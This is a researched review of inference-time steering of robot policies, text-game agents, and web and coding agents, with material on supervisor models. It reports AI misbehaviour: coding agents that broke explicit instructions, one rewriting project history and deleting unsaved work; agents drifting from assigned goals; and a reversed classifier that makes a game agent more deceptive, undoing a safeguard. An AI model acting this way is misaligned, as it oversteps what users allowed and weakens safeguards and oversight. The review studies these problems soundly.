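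Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. In an experiment from *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), seven Claude Opus agents each investigated one failing robot task, with access to the policy's internal activity. One agent discovered that the word "left" moved the arm diagonally, so a cube ended up behind a bowl instead of beside it. The agent's edit to the policy corrected about a third of the error, but also made the gripper open when it should have closed. The agent submitted the original policy, as did three of the other six.

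## Steering a finished policy without retraining it

A user who knows why a robot failed may still have no way to retrain it. If the policy can already produce the behaviour the user wants, influencing its choice of actions may be enough, without changing its parameters. On a robot, a user's click or sketch can bias the movement the policy generates. In a text-based game, a classifier's ratings of the available choices can make an agent less likely to lie or kill.

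### How a diffusion policy turns noise into a movement

Suppose a box stands between a robot's gripper and a cup. Half the human demonstrations pass 10 cm left of the box's centre, and half pass 10 cm right of it. A policy trained to predict a single movement with the least average squared error will predict the average, 0 cm, and drive the arm into the box. *Hyper-DP3* (2026) describes this averaging as a frequent problem with behavioural cloning. The method in *Diffusion Policy* (2023) avoids it by generating one complete movement at a time, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right.

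During training, a program adds random noise to a demonstrated movement, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) gives the standard training objective, which the network minimises:

E[‖ε − ε_θ(aᵏ, k, s)‖²]

Here ε is the noise, aᵏ is the noisy movement at noise level k, s is the robot's state, and ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise. When it runs, a *diffusion policy* starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean movement remains.

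We can see how it settles on a route by reducing the movement to one number, the distance to the right of the box's centre. Suppose the noisy value is 5 cm. Early on, when the noise has a standard deviation of 20 cm, either route could have produced that value, and the best estimate of the clean value is 1.2 cm. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 3 cm, the same noisy value almost certainly came from the right-hand route, and the best estimate is 10 cm. The early steps largely decide the route, and the later ones fill in the details. Different starting noise can send the arm along the other route.

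### Clicks, sketches and nudges

In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) let a user influence a policy's movements by clicking on a point in the camera image, sketching a path or nudging the robot arm. The system scores a movement by its average distance from the clicked point, or by the sum of its distances from the sketch at matching moments. A nudge replaces the start of the movement, and the policy generates the rest.

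The simplest way to use a score is *ranking*, in which the policy generates a batch of movements and the robot executes the one with the best score. Ranking never distorts a movement, but it is limited to the movements in the batch.

*Guided diffusion* acts earlier, while the movement is still taking shape. At each step, the policy subtracts from the unfinished movement τ (tau) an amount proportional to

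ε_θ(τ, i) + β∇ξ(τ, z)

The first term is the predicted noise at level i. In the second term, ξ is the distance between the movement and the user's input z, ∇ξ is the direction in which that distance grows fastest, and β sets how strongly the user's input counts. If β is too high, the input can pull the movement through a wall.

Wang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of probabilities. Guided diffusion roughly samples from a weighted sum of the policy's distribution and the user's, whereas a movement that satisfies both should come from their product. For example, a user might draw a careless line through a wall:

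| Route | Policy | User's sketch | Equal-weight sum | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the wall | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Right of the wall | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Through the wall | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the sum, the robot hits the wall 30% of the time, while with the product it never does and still takes the route closer to the sketch more often. Wang and colleagues get closer to the product with *stochastic sampling*, which repeats the guided step several times at each noise level before moving to the next.

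### Following the user or finishing the task

The first test of these methods was in a simulated maze. The policy had learned from 4 million steps of collision-free movement, but some of the 100 test sketches ran through walls.

| Method | Distance from sketch to closest path | Paths that hit a wall |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.27 | 1% |
| Ranking | 0.16 | 1% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 6% |
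| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 1% |

Ranking made no difference to another type of policy, which generated nearly the same path every time. Its distance from the sketch stayed at 0.26.

In a simulated block-stacking task, a user in a virtual-reality headset sketched a path to the block the robot should move next. With ranking, the robot chose the intended block only 33% of the time, but it handled every block successfully. With strong guided diffusion, it chose the intended block 86% of the time but handled blocks successfully only 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues then switched the guidance off for the second half of the denoising steps. The robot still chose the intended block 83% of the time, and its handling success rose to 84%. Guidance in the early steps was enough to select the block, and the policy could then produce a feasible movement without it.

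The last test used a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The policy had learned from 60 demonstrations each of putting a bowl in a microwave and putting it in a sink. Users saw which action the robot was about to take and tried to make it take a different one.

| User's input | Robot did what the user chose | Robot's action succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Click, with guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
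| Click, with stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
| Physical correction | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Moving the arm by hand was the most reliable way to change the robot's action, but it often left the arm in a position the policy couldn't handle. The robot successfully did what the user chose, the measure that matters most to users, slightly less often than it did without any steering. Clicking with stochastic sampling was clearly better, though it still failed to produce the desired result 45% of the time. Wang and colleagues left a formal user study to future work.

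### Giving the policy a draft

A robot that has made a mistake may need a movement its policy would hardly ever generate. For such cases, *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model that proposes its own movement.

The user draws a line or marks a point on the camera image, or gives a rough direction in words. A small vision-language-action model with 0.77 billion parameters turns this input into a *draft*, a complete short sequence of actions. The model fills in details the user didn't specify, such as how the wrist should turn and how fast the arm should move.

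The draft model learned from 500 recordings of the same type of robot, and nobody had to draw sketches for them. A program traced the gripper's upcoming path on each image and treated the line as if a person had drawn it to request that movement. It also shifted and rescaled the lines at random, because people draw imprecisely.

The frozen policy then refines the draft. The system mixes the draft a with random noise ε,

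z = (1 − γ)a + γε

and the policy removes the noise in its usual way. At γ = 0 the robot executes the draft unchanged, and at γ = 1 nothing of the draft is left and the policy acts alone. Since a sketch often covers several of the policy's short action sequences, γ rises from one sequence to the next. If it starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.2 each time, the draft has a weight of 0.8 in the first sequence, 0.2 in the fourth and none in the fifth.

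In practice, control passed from the draft to the policy too abruptly, because even a few denoising steps could change the draft a lot. Zou and colleagues therefore run the policy's denoising process backwards from the draft to find the noise that would have produced it, then mix that noise with random noise. Control then shifts at a nearly steady rate.

The RoboPrompt experiments used a real robot arm that picked up bread and put it in a pot or in the left or right slot of a toaster. All the demonstrations carried the same written instruction, so the policies had no input indicating which target the user wanted. The three policies were a diffusion policy and two large pretrained robot models, π0.5 and FastWAM.

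| Policy | Task progress without steering | Task progress with steering | User inputs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 59.6% | 79.9% | 2.6 |
| Diffusion policy | 46.5% | 64.7% | 4.2 |
| FastWAM | 46.2% | 57.3% | 3.0 |

(The figures with steering are averages over the three targets.)

With every policy, the arm moved in the direction the user indicated at least 97% of the time, but moving in the right direction doesn't guarantee a good grasp. With FastWAM, the arm followed every input, yet average progress was only 57%.

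Zou and colleagues also recruited six volunteers who had never used the system. After a five-minute introduction, each steered the π0.5 policy through five attempts to put bread in a toaster. They made about as much progress as experienced users and far more than the policy made alone. But they had to step in more often than experienced users, who could anticipate failures and prevent them. This is encouraging evidence that newcomers can steer a robot, although it covers only 30 attempts at one assigned task.

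### Making a game agent lie less

An agent that chooses from a written list of actions is easier to steer, because a program can adjust the probability of each action directly. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text-based games with labels on choices that involve lying, stealing, killing and other harms. The agents had learned to score points through Q-learning, and the games often reward harmful choices.

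The researchers trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm, using labelled choices from other games. When the agent reaches a decision, the classifier rates every choice on the list, and the system converts the ratings into probabilities that favour the less harmful ones. It then mixes them with the agent's own probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α)P_RL(a) + αP_attribute(a)

P_RL comes from the trained agent, P_attribute comes from the classifier, and α sets the classifier's share. If the user wants to reduce several kinds of harm, P_attribute is the unweighted average over the classifiers for those harms.

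Suppose the agent can lie to a guard or tell the truth. Its policy gives lying 0.8 and honesty 0.2, while the deception classifier gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With equal weights, α is 0.5:

- lying: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45
- honesty: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

Honesty is now the likelier choice, but an agent that samples from these probabilities will still lie 45% of the time.

The formula is a weighted sum, like the one that sent the robot through the wall. Sampling from it means that the classifier makes each decision with probability α and the policy makes it otherwise. The classifier doesn't account for winning the game. Even at α = 0.2, the policy makes ten decisions in a row only about 11% of the time, which may be why modest steering lowered the scores so much.

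### What the agents gave up

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten games that were not used to train the classifiers. The table shows points as a percentage of those available, and harms on a scale where an agent that chooses at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
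| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 92 | 104 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Trained with a penalty for harm | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |

(Each steered agent targeted one harm. The deception and killing columns show the agents that targeted those harms, and the first two columns are averages over all of them.)

At α = 0.5, violations fell by more than a third, but only to the level of random play, and the agents kept just a fifth of their lead in points over a random player. The agent in the last row, which comes from the MACHIAVELLI paper, committed only slightly more violations than these agents and kept nearly all its points.

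Steering did better against one specific harm. An agent steered away from deception at α = 0.5 had a deception score of 79, compared with 98 for the agent trained with a penalty. A user who wants to stop one behaviour and has no time to retrain the agent might accept the lost points.

The same formula can make an agent more harmful. Mujtaba and colleagues took the agent trained with a penalty and reversed the classifier's preference. At α = 0.8, the agent's deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent trained only for points. They present this as a way to undo mistaken or unwanted alignment, but anyone who controls the classifier and the weight can also use it to undo a safeguard without changing the policy.

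### When every option is bad

Steering can help only if a good option is available. In a game, that option has to be on the list of actions, although the mixing formula can select it even if the policy almost never would. Some scenes in MACHIAVELLI offer only harmful choices, and others require a violation before the player can progress. An agent that used the true labels to avoid deception still scored 34 for deception. Avoiding one harm can also lead to another, since a scene may let the player lie instead of kill.

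A robot can usually choose only among movements that its policy generates. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model draws a suitable path on the first camera image. The robot executes whichever of five movements sampled from its policy stays closest to that path. This raised success rates on real robots by an average of 35 percentage points. In simulation, taking more than eight samples brought no further benefit. The gains were largest on tasks where the policy often failed, perhaps because its samples varied more there.

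If all the sampled movements are bad, the program that chooses between them should reject them all. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, found that a vision-language model may pick a bad one with high confidence. They added a "none of the above" option and used labelled examples to calibrate the confidence threshold for ruling out an option. This produces a shortlist that contains a correct option at a rate the user sets. If one movement is left on the shortlist, the robot executes it. If several are left, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take over and learns from the takeover.

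Another approach is to improve the candidates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning*, add noise to the best movements, have the policy clean them up again, and repeat this for ten rounds. Average success on six real tasks rose by about 30 percentage points for each of two policies. They argue that many failures come from poor selection, not a lack of ability. One policy handled a mug successfully 54% of the time without help, so it could clearly generate the right movement. But because the same policy cleans up every new candidate, the candidates stay close to what it has already learned.

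RoboPrompt's drafts can go beyond the policy's usual movements, but they depend on what the draft model learned from its 500 recordings. The system also can't yet control a multi-fingered hand.

A robot's movement can look right and still fail on contact. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses vision to choose the movement and predicted touch to adjust it. When steered by camera images alone, the robot could choose a sensible path with a pipette and still spill the liquid. With touch alone, it gripped the pipette properly but missed the user's goal. The combined system performed at least 33% better overall than steering with either sense alone.

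### Keeping the correction

A click affects only the movement it steers, and a classifier has to keep running. But developers can make the change last by training the policy on successful steered runs, much as they do with takeovers. Zhang and Shah did this without any human demonstrations. On their hardest simulated task, stacking blocks, the policy's success rate without steering rose from 31.3% to 59.2%. After two or three rounds of retraining with RoboPrompt, the average number of user inputs needed in the bread task fell from 2.60 to 0.47. Zou and colleagues had to discard some successful runs first, because training on hesitant or roundabout movements made the robot jerky.

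### What someone has to build first

Users have little to do because developers have already done the rest of the work. Wang and colleagues needed a policy that had learned several ways to act, and a depth camera to convert a click on a flat image into a point in the room. For each task, Wu and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations to train the policy and another 250 robot runs to train a model that predicts what the robot will see and feel. *SteerAct* (2026) steers a policy by adjusting a feature inside its network, using a successful run as a reference for how that feature should vary over time.

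For the game agents, developers had to train a classifier for every harm a user might want to reduce, and they had few examples of the rare harms to train on. The classifier for killing detected 94% of the choices that involved killing, but judging by its published scores, only about one in nine of the choices it flagged did. The one for unfair treatment was right 67% of the time. Mujtaba and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed violations, but a false alarm can steer the agent away from a harmless choice that would have earned points. They did not test whether users could choose a sensible value for α.

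Language models may reduce this work. In Li and colleagues' system, GPT-4o uses the user's instruction and the scene to write code that scores each movement, so nobody has to train a separate scoring model. After the robot moves, GPT-4o also checks whether the action matched the instruction, and it can rewrite the code and try again. A user who can't read the code will discover a misunderstanding only by watching the robot.

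## Redirecting web and coding agents in the middle of a task

A language-model agent is easier to redirect than a robot in one respect, because the user can type a new instruction while it is working. But by the time the message arrives, the agent may have filled in forms, edited files or sent emails to carry out the old instruction.

### How a message reaches a running agent

A *turn* is everything the agent does between receiving a prompt and stopping. Each time the program that runs the agent calls the language model, it sends the conversation so far, including the user's request and any tool results. The model can't receive anything new during a call, so a message takes effect at the next call at the earliest.

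Suppose a developer asks an agent to rebuild a website's login system around one method and then decides on another. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a guide for programmers who build on the Copilot coding agent, describes two ways to deliver the change. The program adds a *steering* message to the conversation as a new user message once any running tool call finishes, so the agent can change course within the same turn. It holds a *queued* message until the turn ends and then starts a new turn for it, which suits an extra request such as fixing the tests afterwards. GitHub recommends queueing most messages. It warns that several steering messages in quick succession can make the agent's work worse, and suggests stopping the turn and starting again if the change is large.

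Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives the user a similar choice. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call, while the agent reads a typed correction after the call finishes.

An agent can also lose a correction during a long conversation. When the conversation exceeds the amount of text the model can handle, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. Users can keep a correction across sessions by writing it as a rule in a file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session, though this doesn't train the model.

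### Work that is already done

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to order two blue shirts, then asks for red ones instead after the blue ones are in the basket. An agent that started with the second request would only have to find red shirts, but the interrupted agent must also remove the blue ones or, if it has already paid, cancel the order or arrange a return.

Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back to an earlier version. It can't undo changes to databases, online services or live software this way. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API. Claude made that estimate from the context of each action, so it may have missed consequences that appeared only later.

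A user may also interrupt an agent with an errand and want it to return to its original task afterward. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) studies this case in navigation, where the agent has to resume its original task from wherever the errand left it.

### Interrupting 165 web tasks

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test of how well agents handle changes to a user's request in the middle of a task. It uses 165 tasks from an existing collection, WebArena-Lite, set on a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a shop's administration system and a map. The agent works by clicking and typing on the site, normally with a limit of 30 model calls.

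Each task comes in three versions. In an *addition*, the user starts with an incomplete request and supplies the missing detail later. In a *revision*, the user starts with a mistake and corrects it. In a *retraction*, the user starts with an extra condition and drops it.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the opening requests and the interruptions, and the researchers reviewed them. The request and the interruption together had to mean the same as the original task, so that the existing answer key would still apply. Each interruption also had to be necessary for the right answer. This makes scoring reliable, but the simulated user never adopts a new goal, because the opening request is always a faulty version of the original task. Opus 4.5 was also one of the six models tested, and may have followed its own phrasing more easily.

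To decide when to interrupt, the researchers let the agent finish the opening request and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

They measured recovery with a *success curve*:

SR(k) = (1/N) Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ (tau) is the number of actions the agent takes after the interruption to complete task i. The bracket equals 1 if τᵢ is k or less, and 0 otherwise. If an agent completes four of five tasks, after 3, 6, 9 and 20 further actions, then SR(10) is 60% and SR(30) is 80%.

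### Most agents recovered quickly or not at all

With every kind of interruption, success rose over roughly the first ten actions and then levelled off. On additions, Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. Within 30 actions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 44%, Claude Haiku 4.5 38%, DeepSeek-V3.1 30%, a Qwen3 model 26% and Mistral Large 3 23%.

In one map task, the user wanted to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. After the agent entered the city centre as the starting point, the user added that the trip started at Randyland, a local art museum. In the failed run, the agent left the city centre in the "From" box and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the box, recalculated both routes and answered. The failed answer would have looked reasonable to a user who didn't check the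 route.

Zou and colleagues also scored agents that never received the message. For Opus 4.5, the published task counts give these success rates:

| Interruption | With the message | Without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% |

The agent almost never succeeded without a needed correction. Every message was supposed to be necessary, but the agent completed 30% of the retraction tasks without being told that the user had dropped a condition. In those tasks, either the condition made no difference to the answer or the agent ignored it.

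The reported results omit the most important comparison, which is how often the same agents succeeded when they had the complete request from the start. Opus 4.5 might have failed many of the remaining 45% of addition tasks even without the interruption, so the results don't show how much harm the interruption did.

Opus 4.5 also did no worse when the interruption came later. It succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through, and in 55% to 57% when it came later. This may be because the messages in InterruptBench were designed to add information without making earlier progress worthless. Interrupting an agent that had already paid for the blue shirts would be a harder test. Zou and colleagues report that weaker models did worse with later interruptions, but their table gives identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four interruption points, which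 looks like a copying error.

### Where the extra cost fell

The agents took about as many actions with an added requirement as without it. The average change ranged from one action fewer for Opus 4.5 to 0.8 more for Sonnet. But the agents used more *tokens*, the word fragments a model produces as it reasons and writes. Opus 4.5 used 8% more and Haiku 44% more.

Most of the extra tokens went to tasks that the agent failed with or without the message. These tasks account for 93% of Haiku's extra tokens, because it kept replanning without making progress. When Opus 4.5 succeeded only because of the message, it used slightly fewer tokens than in its failed run without the message. The largest increases were on tasks that an agent had completed without the message but failed with it. Sonnet had four such cases and averaged 22 more actions and about 8,600 more tokens in them. But no model had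 more than five such cases among the additions.

Revisions and retractions often saved effort. Opus 4.5 used about 28% fewer tokens with either kind of message, probably because it stopped looking for something that didn't exist or that the user no longer wanted.

### Several messages instead of one

In another experiment, the opening request had several faults, and up to three follow-up messages corrected them. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

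| Model | No messages | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5 | 21.2 | 36.4 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 33.3 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 33.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 21.2 | 20.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 |

Each message supplied something the agent needed, so an agent with only one of the three was usually still working on the wrong task. The results therefore don't mean that interrupting an agent more often makes it more successful. DeepSeek's decline after the third message was a single task, from 35 completed to 34.

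Opus 4.5 completed 42% of tasks when the rest of the request arrived over three interruptions, and 52% to 55% when it arrived in one. The model had the same information by the end in both cases. The opening requests were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a goal is harder to piece together from several corrections than from one.

### Newer models in longer programming sessions

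All six models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a related test, covers some of them and includes the comparison that InterruptBench lacks. Each model worked on 75 programming tasks with full instructions at the start, then on the same tasks with a simulated user who began with a vague request, inspected the agent's work and revealed the requirements one at a time.

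| Model | Full instructions at the start | Requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The two strongest models solved about half as many tasks in the gradual version, which cost 2.1 to 3.5 times as much for the four models with published prices. Only part of the drop came from modelling the simulated user on exacting senior developers. Opus 4.8 still solved only 29.3% of the tasks with a blander user who gave requirements when asked.

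Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT 5.5 label the causes of the failures. About a third of the labels were for requirements the agent had received earlier but never carried out, another third were for ordinary programming mistakes, and about 12% were for requirements the simulated user had failed to mention.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recordings of real programming sessions, with a simulated user who speaks only when the agent's progress calls for it. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections. In both tests, however, the user can reply only when the agent has stopped or asked something, so neither measures what happens when a message arrives in the middle of a turn.

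### How people supervise a coding agent

Real users have more choice about when to step in. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic examined how they supervised Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they turned on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes the difference to how they supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

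That explanation is reasonable, but the figures don't establish that experience caused the change. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the start.

Claude Code's default mode has also changed. In recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. The 2026 percentages may therefore describe a way of working that new users no longer learn.

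People seldom interrupted because they had changed their minds. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% changed the requirements. If people interrupt 5% to 9% of turns, they interrupt to change the requirements in about one turn in every 200 to 400. InterruptBench's additions and revisions look more like missing context and corrections, so its simulated users may be more realistic than its title, *When Users Change Their Mind*, suggests.

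### How often the agent asks

The agent can also stop and ask before it goes wrong. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather test results or other diagnostic information, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to get passwords or access, and 11% to get approval.

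Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often Claude asks them.

In *SWE-chat*, an independent study, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, which the researchers note is much lower than Anthropic reported. People interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. It is unclear why the findings differ. Anthropic's sample is far larger and mostly earlier, the open-source developers are early adopters, and the studies may count questions differently.

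In the open-source data, people mostly corrected the agent after it had finished. They objected to its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues classed few users as "mind changers", people who redirect the goal partway through a session. These users accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others.

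### Who notices the mistake, and how much it costs

Some of these corrections repeat what the user had already said. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used a language model to find 16,118 cases in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change to let one column be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full migration.

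The logs rarely show how a problem ended. Of the 1,504 cases where they do, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and 3% with the agent correcting itself without prompting. These figures overstate how much agents depend on their users, because Tang and colleagues counted a mistake only if the developer had objected to it or corrected it, so errors that an agent quietly fixed itself would not appear.

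About 90% of the cases damaged nothing and only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and nine of those affected the wider project or something outside it. In one, an agent rewrote a project's saved history and deleted work that nobody had saved there yet. The researchers argue that damage was rare partly because developers were watching, which will be harder to rely on as people leave agents to work for longer.

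### Does the user need to know how to program?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. On average, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. This division suggests that a user might need to know a lot about the task but not much about programming.

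To test this, Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating applied to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust would count as a beginner. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which rules a script must follow to reconcile accounts and spotting a month-end case it handled wrongly.

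The study counted a session as a *verified success* if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence for it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These comparisons adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user had a software job.

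Claude also did more work per instruction for experts. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and a typical prompt from an expert led to about twelve.

Occupation made much less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified successes 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers did slightly better than software workers, perhaps because they were more likely to tell Claude when they got what they wanted.

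People outside software seem able to direct a coding agent, and most of the benefit of expertise came from a working knowledge of the task. They also chose their own goals, unlike the participants in most of the robot studies. The accountant in Anthropic's example is close to the non-expert user that designers of steering methods have in mind. She can correct the script without understanding Python or knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

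This evidence has several weaknesses. Anthropic studied its own product, and people who expected to fail with it may never have tried it. Occupation is an imperfect measure of programming skill, since many scientists and analysts can program. The occupation figures also appear to be raw shares of sessions, unadjusted for task difficulty, which may have differed between the groups.

Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript. If a session goes badly and Claude has to keep correcting the user, the user will look less expert, whatever they knew at the start. The link between expertise and success may therefore be weaker than it appears. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether anyone used the code afterwards.

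Some faults are invisible to a person who knows only the task. The accountant, for example, could confirm that every account balanced and not notice that her script let a stranger read the files. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security checker on the code that developers saved. The checker found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 when the person and the agent wrote it together and 0.12 when the person wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, and the checker can raise false alarms.

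## Training a second model to decide when to intervene

As people leave agents to work for longer, they are less likely to catch a mistake as it happens. Developers can train a second language model to supervise the first. The Atari Blocker, an earlier supervisor, learned by imitating a human overseer. The newer supervisors learn mainly from how tasks turn out, so a person doesn't have to judge every action. They also learn when to step in, whereas the language model that directed the firefighting aircraft stepped in on a timer.

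### Agents that lose track of the goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues defined *goal drift* in *Technical Report* (2025) as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original goal over time. They told language-model agents to pursue one goal, such as low emissions, in a simulated investment fund, then showed them news and emails that favoured profit. All four models, from 2024, drifted to some extent.

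*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found that models from 2025 barely drifted under this pressure. But several did drift when they took over from an older model that had already drifted and whose messages were still in the conversation.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any case where a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent's first search identifies the actress it needs to answer a question, but it spends three more searches on the same film. In the other, one agent in a team checks answers and keeps rejecting correct ones, so the others keep redoing finished work. This kind of drift is hard to spot because each extra search or check looks reasonable on its own.

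### A quick check, then a written note

Shen and colleagues' supervisor reads the question and the agent's history before each action. It first makes a cheap estimate of whether the next action will strongly influence the outcome. The model doesn't write anything at this stage. The system only reads off the probabilities that its next word would be "yes" or "no":

v = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

The probability that the supervisor goes on to the second stage rises with v and falls as the threshold τ increases. If v is 0.8, the probability is 0.8 at τ = 0.5 and about 0.31 at τ = 0.9.

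In the second stage, the supervisor reasons at length and writes a note of one to three sentences with advice such as which search to run next. The agent sees the note for one action only. The quick check takes about 0.3 seconds, and writing a note takes about 30 seconds.

To train both stages, the researchers return to intermediate states from earlier runs. At each one, the supervisor writes four different notes. The agent then finishes the task twice after each note and twice without one. The score is the word overlap between the agent's answer and a reference answer, so "actress Ingrid Bergman" would score 0.8 if the reference were "Ingrid Bergman". The *priority* of a state s is the average absolute change in score:

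q(s) = (1/G) Σ |Rⱼ − b|

Here G is the number of notes, Rⱼ is the average score after note j, and b is the average score without a note. Three invented states show how the measure behaves:

| What the agent is about to do | No note | Scores after the four notes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose its next topic | 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 |
| Reword a search | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.05 |
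| Give the right answer | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

Training the quick check works like learning a reward from human comparisons. For two states from the same task, training adjusts the supervisor's estimates so that the higher-priority state is likely to rank first.

The second stage uses *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares a group of outputs for the same situation. The group includes the run without a note. Training makes notes more probable if they score above the group's average and less probable if they score below it. In the first row of the table, it would encourage the first note and discourage the last.

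Priority doesn't depend on whether a change is good or bad, so the state in the last row ranks highest even though every note there does harm. A supervisor that reaches the second stage with a single agent has to write a note, so it can't reverse the decision to intervene. GRPO should make harmful notes rarer, but the group average is a weak safeguard. If the score is 0.4 without a note and 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 with one, the average of all five scores is 0.12. The first note scores above that average, so training encourages it, even though writing no note would have scored higher.

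### One note per question

Shen and colleagues tested the supervisor on seven question-answering benchmarks. The agent was a small model from 2024 that searched Wikipedia, and it averaged 42.7 points out of 100 on its own. They also had the supervisor write a plan at the start or check the answer at the end, which are both more familiar approaches. The table shows the change in the average score.

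| Help from the second model | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
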